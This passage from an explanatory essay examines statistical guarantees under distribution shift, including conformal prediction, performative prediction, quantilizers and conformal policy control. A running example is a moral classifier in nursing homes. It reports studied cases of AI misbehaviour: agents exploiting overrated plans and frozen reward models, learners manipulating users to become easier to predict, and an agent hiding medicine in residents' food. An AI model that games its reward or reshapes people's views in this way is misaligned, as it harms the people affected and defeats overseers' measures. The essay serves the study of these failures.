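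Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 90% coverage for every group above a chosen share of the population. When the prediction is a number, they prove that meeting this requirement for every group with a share of 1% or more is essentially no easier than achieving 99.9% coverage overall. With 999 calibration cases, 99.9% coverage sets the threshold at the highest score. One forum post that the classifier got badly wrong could then make nearly every set contain both verdicts.

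Guarantees for a few groups named in advance are more practical. The engineer computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases. A forum sample of 999 would contain about ten cases without consent, which is barely enough for 90% coverage. The engineer can also group cases by their correct verdict. A threshold computed only from unacceptable actions ensures that the set includes "unacceptable" for at least 90% of such actions, and an engineer worried about approving a poisoning could raise that figure to 99%.

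If a group has no calibration cases, its threshold is infinite and its prediction sets always contain both verdicts. That is a sensible response to a new kind of moral question. But somebody has to define the group before such a question arises, and the software has to assign the question to that group.

### How much coverage a shift can remove

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that coverage in a new population is at least 1 − α minus the total variation distance from the calibration population, because the probability of any event, including a miss, can differ between the two populations by at most that distance. For a target of 90% and a distance of 0.6, the guaranteed minimum is 30%. In the nursing homes, the distance is 0.39 and the minimum is 51%. If the sets always miss when the affected person cannot consent and cover 90.9%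 of other cases, coverage in the homes is about 55%, not far above the minimum. A shift towards easier cases would raise coverage.

The homes can't reliably estimate this distance from samples, but *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage depends only on how much the distribution of the scores changes, which can be far less than the change in the cases. However, computing these scores requires knowing the right verdict in each case, so the homes can't use their unlabelled log to measure how much the distribution has changed.

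The prediction sets grow on strange cases only if the classifier becomes less confident, and a classifier can be very confident about a case unlike any it has seen. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a partial remedy, in which a second model flags unusual inputs. The engineer can guarantee, with high probability, that this model flags at most 5% of ordinary cases and that the sets for the remaining ordinary cases have 90% coverage. Neither guarantee limits how many truly new cases pass without a flag.

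### An audit of language models

Coverage can fail even when the cases and the right answers stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on four datasets of questions with a fixed list of possible answers. They varied two settings that engineers often change after training, using three levels of quantization and four temperatures, for twelve combinations. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model concentrates its probability on its most likely answers.

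In the main comparison, the models ran with 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5, and only the calibration settings varied. The target was 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, average coverage was 90.2% when the calibration settings matched. It averaged 63.9% over the eleven mismatched settings, and 50.8% when Doula and Mühlhäuser took the worst setting for each model.

Lowering the moral classifier's temperature can remove the right verdict from the set. Suppose the classifier gives the right verdict a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7, and the set includes any verdict with a probability of at least 0.3. The set then contains both verdicts. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.16 and 0.84. At the same threshold, the set now contains only the wrong verdict, although the classifier still ranks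 the two in the same order.

The size of the effect varied a great deal. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, average coverage under mismatched settings was 82.7%. On a dataset of commands for mobile phones, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. On DBpedia-14, a text classification task, some models lost coverage while others exceeded the target. In another comparison on that dataset, averaged over the models' temperature settings, coverage under the worst calibration setting ranged from 22% to 89% depending on the model.

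None of the datasets was about morality, and larger models may behave differently. The result still matters for the moral classifier, because a software update that nobody thought of as a change to its judgement could invalidate the stated error rate. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that calibrating under every setting and using the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases, though it made the sets larger. This repair works because engineers can list the settings in advance, which they can't do for future moral questions.

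### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction to handle a change in the mix of cases. The method weights the scores using the likelihood ratios. The new case also has a weight, and its score is treated as infinite because its right verdict is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score for which the cases scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. If the ratios are exact and the right verdicts have not changed, the sets have at least 90% coverage in the new population.

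In the forum sample of 999, the ten or so cases without consent again have a weight of 40 each, and the others about 0.61. If those ten also have the ten highest scores, the threshold for another case without consent is the second highest score. As with the weighted error estimate, a few forum posts have much of the total weight, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this makes the actual coverage more variable.

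The method usefully gives both verdicts when a case is unfamiliar enough. With these weights, any case more than about 111 times as probable in the homes as on the forum has over a tenth of the total weight by itself, so its set contains both verdicts. The theorem does not cover cases that the forum never produces, such as the software that speaks in a dead mother's voice, but an engineer could reasonably extend the rule to always give both verdicts for them.

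The ratio is hard to know because an engineer has to estimate it from the text of many new entries, and a single unprecedented question is only one entry. The estimate may also be too low if the question uses familiar words. For example, "A man comforts his father with his mother's voice" might look like an ordinary family story.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more general theorem that also allows the right answers to change. It requires the likelihood ratio for every pair of a description and a verdict. Supplying that for a new moral question would require knowing how much more often "unacceptable" is now the right answer, which is most of what the homes wanted to learn from the classifier.

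### Correcting the error rate afterwards

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without any assumption about how cases arise. Their method replaces the fixed α with a working value α_t and updates it after each case:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value used in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and so tends to enlarge the next set. A success raises it by 0.0005.

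The proof first shows that α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Once α_t falls below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so α_t can't fall any further. A similar argument limits how high it can rise. Since α_t equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the earlier differences α − err_t, that sum is bounded too, and the average miss rate has to approach α. Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the miss rate after T cases is within 181/T of the target, even if an adversary chooses the cases. That margin is still 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and shrinks to one point only after 18,100.

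Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis when α was fixed, but the adaptive version stayed close to 90%. The true volatility is known the next day, so every prediction can be checked.

Moral decisions have no equivalent of the closing price. Later events may show that a lie upset somebody, but not whether telling it was wrong. The homes could ask a panel to judge every case afterwards, which would control the long-run rate of disagreement with the panel. But if the panel has to judge every case anyway, it might as well do so before the staff act.

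*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because coverage holds only on average over the stream of cases. After a sudden change, the method could miss 23 times in a row before α_t fell below 0 and the sets contained both verdicts. If one of those 23 decisions withdrew somebody's treatment, a lower error rate the next year would not undo it.

### Validity for any distribution

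Prinster and colleagues prove that conformal prediction can achieve its stated coverage for any joint distribution of the calibration cases and the new case that has a probability density. Their proof starts from the rank argument. Suppose we see all 1,000 cases with their right verdicts, without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Without it, some are more likely than others, but the joint distribution determines these probabilities, which can serve as the weights.

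Prinster and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles to using this in full generality. Computing the weights means evaluating the density for every possible ordering of the cases, and the number of orderings of 1,000 cases has 2,568 digits. The engineer also has to know the density.

The second obstacle is more serious for a new moral question. The joint distribution includes the probability of each verdict given the description and the earlier cases, so anyone who knew it would already know how probable "unacceptable" was and would not need the calibration cases. The theorem therefore shows that a valid set exists, but it does not help the nursing homes find one for a question whose answer they don't know.

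The result is more useful when the unknown part cancels out. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to choose a new protein to make. The choice depends on the training data, so the new case is not exchangeable with the old ones. The engineer can still compute the weights, because the probability with which the algorithm picks each protein is known and a protein's properties do not depend on how it was chosen.

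Prinster and colleagues extended this to many rounds of choosing and retraining, using an approximation based on only the last few rounds. In simulated protein design, their method kept its coverage where earlier methods lost it. Some of its intervals were infinitely wide, which corresponds to a set containing both verdicts.

An AI agent that chooses its own actions could know its choice probabilities in the same way. The other fact is harder to assume for moral decisions. A protein's brightness doesn't depend on which algorithm selected it, but if a nursing home makes a policy of telling comforting lies, residents may stop trusting the staff, and the next lie may no longer be acceptable.

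## An agent that changes the world it was trained on

When a classifier approves comforting lies and residents stop trusting the staff as a result, it has changed the cases it must judge next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained in summer also leaves its training distribution when it is used on snowy roads, but its predictions did not cause that shift.

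Systems are sometimes built to cause such a shift. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen. The PAC bound and the domain adaptation bounds take the new population as given, but an agent that acts on its own verdicts helps to produce it. The agent can create new kinds of situation, search for the actions that score highest under its learned values, and change the people whose judgements supply the labels.

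In the simplest case, an agent creates new kinds of situation. A classifier that only gives advice would encounter the software that speaks in a dead mother's voice after someone else had written it. An agent that can write software might write that program itself, perhaps because a familiar voice is the easiest way to calm a distressed resident. Likewise, in Hibbard's design, molecular smiley faces would exist only because the machine had made them. Maier, Maier and David (2025) note in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a system's effect on its own data grows with its power to transform its surroundings, so we should expect more capable agents to leave their training distributions sooner.

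### Searching for the highest rating

Even if an agent invents no actions, it does not choose at random from the actions it could take. Suppose an agent plans the care of residents, and the moral classifier rates each plan. One plan in a million is terrible but gets a higher rating than any good plan. If staff submit 100 random plans, the chance that they include such a plan is 0.01%.

The classifier overrates one random plan in a million, so an agent that generates ten million independent plans will produce ten overrated ones on average. The probability that it produces at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, which is about 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 0.99995. Overrated plans have the highest ratings, so the agent will almost certainly choose one of them and carry it out.

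The likelihood-ratio bound gives a general version of this. Choosing the best of N independent options makes any kind of option at most N times as probable as it was in a single draw, so the error rate on the chosen option is at most N times the error rate on a random one. To guarantee a 1% error rate on the best of ten million plans, the classifier may err on at most one random plan in a billion. A held-out test would need about 6.9 billion cases without a mistake to support that error rate.

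Real options are not independent, and many of the ten million plans would be small variations on one another. The overrated plans would therefore come in clusters, and a random search might miss them all. But a search that keeps modifying the best-rated plan so far tends to move towards such clusters, and could reach one after far fewer attempts.

Ordinary errors matter too. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the best-rated option to be worse than its rating. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the expected overstatement is

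(1 − h²)·σ·κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The last factor, κ, is the number of standard deviations by which the best-rated option is expected to exceed the average. If half the variance is error, then on average half of the winner's apparent lead is error as well.

The other half of the lead is real, so a longer search still finds better plans here, although they turn out worse than their ratings. The gains also come slowly, because κ is at most √(2 ln N), as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states. This bound is 3.7 for a thousand options and 5.7 for ten million.

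Whether a long search ends badly depends on the rare, very large errors. Maier and colleagues summarise recent theorems showing that if very large errors are rarer than very large true values, harder optimisation keeps helping. If they are more common, the top-rated options are rated highly mostly because of error, and their true value can fall as the rating rises. Maier and colleagues consider the second case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because a rating leaves out many features of the world and errors can grow along any of them. But the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and nobody knows how a moral classifier's largest errors are distributed. Maier and colleagues point out that nobody can therefore tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm.

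Testing a learned reward on ordinary cases may not reveal that it will fail when a system optimizes for it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The learned reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score that is highest for the rare output, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. At these frequencies, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, so the reward appears reliable. But a system that always picks the output with the highest reward picks the worst one every time, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

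Optimising a judge's score may raise the true reward at first, then lower it as optimisation gets stronger. In a small model that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) solves exactly, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to about 0.40. With a different judge, whose largest error is on an output that was common before optimisation, the true reward falls from the start.

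The rise and fall also occurs in trained systems. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reproduce an experiment on Atari games that used a reward model, a network trained on people's feedback to score what an agent does. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept increasing while its actual game score plummeted.

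Leike and colleagues suggest collecting feedback while the agent learns, so that people can correct the reward model on the agent's current behaviour. They cite several successes with learned rewards in games and simulated movement. In a nursing home, however, people might not see a harmful plan until the agent has carried it out.

A designer could also combine the ratings of several judges and choose cautiously. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this can greatly reduce the damage, but judges built from different models or random starting points do not necessarily make different errors. If all of them overrate the same plan, the search can still find it.

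### Changing the people who supply the labels

A news recommender that predicts what its users will click can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and his co-authors regard changing the users as a form of cheating. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which is covariate shift. Repeated exposure to a false story makes people more likely to believe it, which is concept shift.

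A moral panel could change in the same way. If its members spend years reading the classifier's verdicts and come to share them, the measured error falls even though the classifier hasn't improved.

Whether a learner exploits such opportunities depends on details of its training, as Krueger and colleagues show with a simple test. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance in the next round, so the learner can predict it perfectly. A learner trained with ordinary gradient descent, which reduces the error on the current data, still predicted zero for both.

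Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Learners that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier numbers to predict later, so the loop tended to copy them. As a result, many populations learned the manipulation, even though the measure of error had not changed.

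In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations change users. It therefore shows an effect of the training method, not how much real news feeds change their users. A company that releases several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best figures a month later is running a similar loop by hand, probably without thinking of it as training.

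One remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

Preventing every change in people's views would be a mistake, since people also change their minds because of good arguments. Krueger and colleagues therefore want learners to have no incentive to change preferences, rather than an incentive to preserve them. If a moral classifier's verdicts do change the panel's views, someone still has to judge whether the panel was persuaded or manipulated, which is itself a moral question.

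### Retraining on the consequences

Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction* that such predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-negating, and that in machine learning they often appear as distribution shift. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the standard framework in 2020. It replaces the single distribution D with a distribution map D(f), which gives the distribution of cases and right answers that results from using predictor f.

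The map's sensitivity, L, limits how much a change in the predictor can change the distribution. For any two predictors f and g, the total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) is at most L times the distance between f and g. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor does better on the distribution it produces, so retraining on data from that distribution leaves it unchanged.

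Suppose the homes use a predictor for one recurring case, a comforting lie to a resident. It outputs θ, the predicted share of families who will find the lie acceptable. Staff tell more such lies when θ is higher, and families get used to them, so the share who accept them is 0.2 + 0.5θ, and L is 0.5. If the engineers start with θ at 0.2, then 30% of families accept the lie. They retrain and set θ to 0.3, after which 35% accept. Each round halves the distance between θ and 0.4, where the prediction matches the share of families who accept.

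Retraining converges in this example because L is below 1 and the engineers minimise squared error. For other measures of error, the usual proof requires that L multiplied by a ratio describing how sharply the error curves is below 1. The error must also be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable predictor can be far from optimal, even when judged only by its own prediction error. In the example, the average squared error at θ = 0.4 is 0.24. If the engineers used θ = 0 instead, only 20% of families would accept, and the error would fall to 0.20. The prediction would be too low, but the error would be smaller because families who mostly agree with one another are easier to predict.

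Miller and colleagues study how to minimise this error directly, taking the predictor's influence into account. For a moral classifier, that could be worse than settling for a stable point, because the predictor can lower its error by making people more predictable. Even at the stable point, the predictor is right about views it has helped to shape. The homes cannot learn from either number whether families ought to accept the lies.

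### When the world responds too strongly

Mahrous and Di Pietro ask when conformal prediction, which gives a set of verdicts with a stated error rate, can achieve that rate at a stable point. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure that uses a finite number of cases can guarantee both the stated error rate and a useful set in every such environment. A set is useless if it always contains every possible answer.

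They illustrate L with a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is at or above a cut-off. A loan raises or lowers the borrower's chance of default by some amount λ, because it provides cash but adds debt. Moving the cut-off changes the outcome only for applicants whose scores are between the old and new values. If each hundredth of the scale contains at most B% of the applicants, L equals λB. With λ = 0.3 and B = 2, L is 0.6. If twice as many applicants are crowded around the cut-off, L is 1.2.

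L depends on the scale of the scores. If the bank scored applicants from 0 to 1,000, the same loans would make L a thousand times smaller. The threshold of 1 therefore has a clear meaning only when the predictor and the population are measured in the same units, for instance when both are probabilities.

This holds in the proof, which we can restate with two nursing homes and a single recurring description. The predictor is a number θ, the estimated probability that "acceptable" is the right verdict. For a small ε, the true probability is θ + ε in the first home, capped at 1 − ε, and θ − ε in the second, but never below ε. L is 1 in both homes because the true probability never changes by more than θ does.

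The only stable point is 1 − ε in the first home and ε in the second. With ε = 0.001, the lie ends up acceptable 99.9% of the time in one home and 0.1% of the time in the other. But at any given θ, the two homes' probabilities differ by at most 0.002. However many cases the engineers plan to collect, a small enough ε makes it impossible to distinguish the homes reliably from those cases. For 90% coverage at the stable point, the set must include "acceptable" in the first home and "unacceptable" in the second. A procedure that cannot distinguish the homes must therefore include both verdicts or fall short of 90% coverage in one of them.

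The theorem shows that more data cannot provide a guarantee that covers every strongly reactive environment, though prediction may still be possible in some of them.

Below the threshold, a guarantee is possible but needs more data. If the true probability is a + Lθ, the stable point is a/(1 − L), so any error in estimating a is multiplied by 1/(1 − L). At L = 0.9, an error of one percentage point becomes ten. To compensate, the engineers must estimate a with one-tenth the error, which requires about a hundred times as many cases, because sampling error falls only with the square root of their number. The number of cases needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so compared with L = 0, it is four times as large at L = 0.5 and about eleven times as large at L = 0.7.

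In simulations, Mahrous and Di Pietro measured how many cases were needed to keep the miss rate within two percentage points of its target. Their fitted formula, 107/(1 − L)² + 97, gives about 200 cases without feedback and 1,290 at L = 0.7. This roughly sixfold increase is somewhat smaller than the theoretical factor because the 97 in the formula does not grow with L.

The method retrains the predictor until it is nearly stable, then collects fresh calibration cases while that predictor is in use. If the predictor is still some distance from the stable one, coverage falls short of its target by at most L times that distance. In a test on real credit data with simulated reactions from borrowers, intervals calibrated on the old data fell well below 90% coverage as the reactions grew stronger. The new method stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider.

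Mahrous and Di Pietro advise estimating L from pilot deployments before relying on a system. If L is too high, they recommend limiting how strongly the predictor affects decisions. L might well be high in the nursing homes, because it grows when people can easily alter the classifier's inputs, and a care worker who wants approval can reword an entry in seconds. A pilot also measures only the responses to what the system did during the pilot. If the agent later finds new things to do, the pilot's estimate of L may be far too low.

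### Strategic and agnostic learning

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the opposing view that a learner should not be blamed for all this. They call a learner "strategic" if it changes the world while it optimises its goal and "agnostic" if the world changes only afterwards. They excuse the later drift because it affects every technology. Netflix's recommender counts as agnostic because it learned from records of what people watched, and binge viewing emerged after its release. Self-driving cars would also count as agnostic if they worked exactly as intended but put drivers out of work and caused unrest.

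Learning from a fixed set of data is provably never strategic. During training, the learner's rule determines its answer to each case but does not affect which case comes next, so the distribution of cases is the same whichever rule the learner picks. The proof is correct, but it does not cover the cases that arise once people act on the answers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call learning from experience in the real world categorically unsafe. They imagine a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed. The cars learn to stop, wait until their confused passengers get out, then lock their doors and drive along the motorway empty.

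Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow such learning in a simulator if a person checks a random sample of the simulated histories. If the person can recognise a bad history, this check gives the same kind of bound as a held-out test for the histories that the policy produces in the simulator. They doubt that a person can always do so. A chatbot rewarded for making people happy might gradually make them less intelligent, and the person checking would see no sign of this in a simulation that does not explicitly track intelligence.

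Suppose engineers train the moral classifier on a fixed set of labelled descriptions, freeze it, and use its ratings to train an agent in real nursing homes. The classifier's training is agnostic and the agent's is strategic, so the distinction still applies and usefully locates the danger in the agent's training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn about nearly the same combination, a product first built from data and then improved by experience. But calling the classifier's training "safe" does not ensure that it will correctly rate the plans the agent seeks out.

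The distinction is harder to apply if nothing learns after release. Engineers could train one model to predict the consequences of plans and another to rate them, both on fixed data. An ordinary search program could then generate ten million plans and carry out the one with the highest rating. By the theorem, the training of both models is agnostic, yet the complete system chooses changes to the world because they raise its score. This system fits the informal definition of "strategic" well, but to identify it as strategic under the formal definition, a developer would have to test the models and the search program together as a single policy.

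Periodic retraining is another difficult case. Suppose the homes retrain their classifier every month on a fixed file of last month's entries. Each round learns from data, so on its own it is agnostic. But the entries in each file depend partly on the previous version's verdicts. If the managers also keep whichever version had the best results, they add an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. In the terms of performative prediction, the theorem about fixed data assumes that L is zero.

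## Conformal policy control and staying close to a safe policy

An agent whose choices shift the distribution of cases can limit that shift, because it decides how often to take each action. Suppose the nursing homes already have a safe policy, a way of making decisions that causes harm rarely enough for them to accept. The engineers let a new policy differ from it as long as, in any situation, the new policy takes each action at most β times as often as the safe policy does.

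A policy's expected harm in a situation is the probability of each action times the average harm it causes, added up over all actions. Write π₀(a) for the safe policy's probability of action a, π(a) for the new policy's, and h(a) for the average harm, which can't be negative. Since π(a) ≤ β·π₀(a) for every action,

Σ π(a)·h(a) ≤ β · Σ π₀(a)·h(a).

The new policy's expected harm is at most β times the safe policy's. If the safe policy causes a catastrophe once in every million decisions and β is 100, the new policy may cause up to one in every 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 1% under the safe policy to as much as 63% under the new one.

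The proof does not depend on what the harm is, so the limit covers harms that nobody has thought of or would recognise. The limit also holds separately in each situation, including situations that never occurred in training. If staff would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm when somebody first offers them software that speaks in a dead mother's voice, an agent with a β of 10 has at most a 1 in 100 chance. But applying the limit requires the probability that staff would take each action in that situation. These probabilities are unknown, so engineers would have to estimate them by training a model to imitate staff, and in a new situation the model's estimates are themselves out-of-distribution predictions.

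### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent based on this inequality. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1%, each action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as probable and the rest are ruled out, so β is 1/q.

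In the earlier example, one care plan in a million was terrible but top-rated, and an agent that searched ten million plans almost certainly chose a terrible one. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of the same plans chooses a terrible plan one time in 10,000.

Among rules that take each action at most β times as often as the base distribution does, none has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. It gives the top action as much probability as this limit allows, then the next, until the probability runs out. The limit is necessary because all the harm might come from an action that the agent takes more often than the limit allows. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) points out that only penalising unusual actions does not solve this problem. The agent still settles on one action, and nothing limits how bad that action is.

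MIRI also discusses the objection that an agent that settles for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do its work. If staff would hand a decision to a maximiser once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q at 1% would do so at most once in ten million.

The inequality covers only harms, which matters if ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary care plans have unseen effects worth +10 and the other half −10, so that they average zero. A policy that picks only from the second half chooses each of those plans twice as often. Its expected harm doubles from 5 to 10, but the benefits that balanced the harm are gone, so its average is −10. Carey concludes that if hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee, and considers this the right model for a fully general autonomous agent.

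Limiting each decision separately also gives weaker protection when decisions are repeated. Suppose a resident comes to serious harm only if an agent makes three particular mistakes in a row, and the safe policy makes each one independently one time in 1,000. The safe policy then makes all three one time in a billion. With a β of 100 on each decision, the agent may make each mistake one time in ten and all three one time in 1,000, a million times as often as the safe policy. The engineers could instead apply the limit to the whole sequence, but a β of 100 spread evenly over 10,000 decisions lets the agent take an action at each decision only about 1.0005 times as often as the safe policy does. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, so computing time is probably not the main obstacle.

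### Choosing β from records

The inequality covers the worst case, in which the actions that become more common are the harmful ones. If the safe policy causes harm in 1% of decisions and the homes tolerate 5%, the new policy can take no action more than five times as often as the safe policy does. Records of past decisions might show that the actions it favours are fairly harmless, which would justify a larger departure from the safe policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to set β.

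Suppose an agent decides what to do when a resident refuses medicine. The homes have records of 1,000 refusals that staff handled under the safe policy, with a note of whether each ended in harm. The engineers also train an optimised policy, by any method they like, to maximise the number of doses taken. Then they limit each action to β times its safe probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%. For a β of 10, this gives:

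| Action | Safe policy | Optimised policy | After the limit | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and ask again | 90% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Ask a relative to help | 9% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Hide the medicine in food | 1% | 60% | 10% | 20% |

Rescaling weakens the limit, so the agent hides the medicine 20 times as often as the safe policy even though β is 10, and the basic inequality applies with a factor of 20. The resulting policy ranges from the safe policy when β is very small to the optimised policy when β is very large.

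The homes choose a tolerated risk α, here 5%. To estimate the risk for a given β, the engineers weight each recorded case by its likelihood ratio, which is the action's new probability divided by its probability under the safe policy. They then add an imaginary case with the worst possible harm and the largest possible weight to represent the agent's next decision. Suppose harm followed in 9 of the 900 cases where staff waited, in none of the 90 where they asked a relative, and in 1 of the 10 where they hid the medicine. At a β of 10, the estimated risk is 4.1%.

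The engineers start with a small β and raise it in whole-number steps until the estimate exceeds 5%. The last value that passes is 13. The agent then hides the medicine in about 25% of refusals, 25 times as often as staff did, whereas the inequality alone would have allowed five times as often.

At deployment, the agent uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the action exceeds the limit. In the example, it always accepts waiting or asking a relative, but it accepts hiding the medicine only 22% of the time and otherwise draws again. This produces the rescaled probabilities without listing every possible action, which would be infeasible for a language model that writes whole care plans. The homes can also change α later without retraining either policy.

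### Why the choice of policy needs its own proof

The optimizer's curse affects a simpler procedure, in which the engineers estimate the risk of many policies from the records and use the boldest one that looks safe. The chosen policy is likely to be riskier than it looks. Suppose 20 policies each have a true risk of 6%, and the engineers estimate each risk from 500 cases. Each policy has about a 20% chance of appearing to meet a 5% limit. If the estimates were independent, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one policy appeared to meet it.

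Ordinary conformal guarantees fail here for the same reason. The weights that Prinster and colleagues derived in 2024 account for an agent whose choices depend on past data, but they give valid sets of answers only for a policy chosen beforehand. If engineers use those sets to choose the policy, the new case also depends on the calibration cases through that choice, which the weights don't account for.

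The repair starts with a hypothetical search that includes the true harm of the new case. Its result, β*, would be the same whichever case was the new one, so the usual conformal argument applies, and any fixed β up to β* keeps the risk within α. The real search uses the worst possible harm for the new case, so it never goes beyond β*. It also stops at the first value that fails, even if a larger β would pass. An earlier method, conformal risk control, requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss, but a policy's risk can go up or down as β changes.

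One problem remains, because the β that the real search finds still depends slightly on which cases are in the records. Prinster and colleagues therefore prove that the expected harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where B is the largest possible harm and ε is, roughly, the average proportional change in β when one recorded case replaces another. With α at 5% and B at 1, an ε of 0.01 adds about one percentage point to the guaranteed risk, and an ε of 0.1 adds 9.5.

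The medicine example is quite unstable. If two of the ten cases of hidden medicine had ended in harm instead of one, the search would have stopped at 7 instead of 13. So the homes can't treat 5% as a firm ceiling unless they have enough records of the actions the agent will favour. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which would take far too long to compute after several rounds of retraining, so the working algorithm approximates them by treating all past policies as one mixture.

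For catastrophes, the method needs a very large number of records. Suppose the homes tolerate one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions and allow the agent to take some actions 100 times as often as staff do. They would then need about a million recorded decisions, with no catastrophe among them, because with fewer the imaginary case alone would exceed the tolerance.

### Three experiments

The first experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* tests the same search on a filter for medical answers rather than on a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The filter removed claims below a confidence threshold to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. A stricter threshold can raise that share if it removes a larger fraction of the true claims than of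 the false ones. Over 25 random splits of the data and 20 target levels from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

The second experiment does test policy control. A learner started with 48 records from one of three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise, and health care use. It then chose ten more records, one at a time, favouring those for which its predictions were most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records likely to count as violations, so this preference led the learner towards forbidden records. With α at 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the learner's predictions improved. In some cases, its predictions became more accurate than those of a learner with no limit, perhaps because it wasted fewer choices on forbidden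 records.

In the third experiment, a small language model searched for strings of 32 symbols that contained four hidden patterns, an artificial version of protein design. Some strings were infeasible, just as some proteins are impossible to produce. Without control, the share of infeasible strings rose above 80%. The method kept that share near the chosen level α, and when α was above 0.6, the search did slightly better than without control.

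A tolerance of 0.6 is reasonable when a failure only wastes a simulated experiment, but no nursing home would accept it for harm to residents. The three experiments show that the search works when a computer can score every failure soon after it happens, but they offer little evidence about harms that take years to appear or that people disagree about.

### What the homes must already know

The method requires a policy whose risk is already at most α. Prinster and colleagues consider this a weak requirement, since any existing practice qualifies if the user sets α high enough. That is true, but the homes still have to establish how much harm their current practice does.

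They also have to observe and score the harm. If residents never find out about the hidden medicine, the records may show no harm, and the search will then allow the agent to hide it more often. In the example, the basic inequality still limits the unrecorded harm, but only to about 25 times the safe policy's. Before the calibration starts, somebody must answer the moral question of whether deceiving a resident is itself a harm.

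Finally, the guarantee holds only if the mix of situations and the results of each action stay the same. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating if the situations change. The agent itself may also change the results, since residents may stop eating if it often hides medicine in their food. Limiting β weakens this feedback but does not remove it. Like the earlier guarantees, this one holds only on average over situations.

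### The price in new ideas

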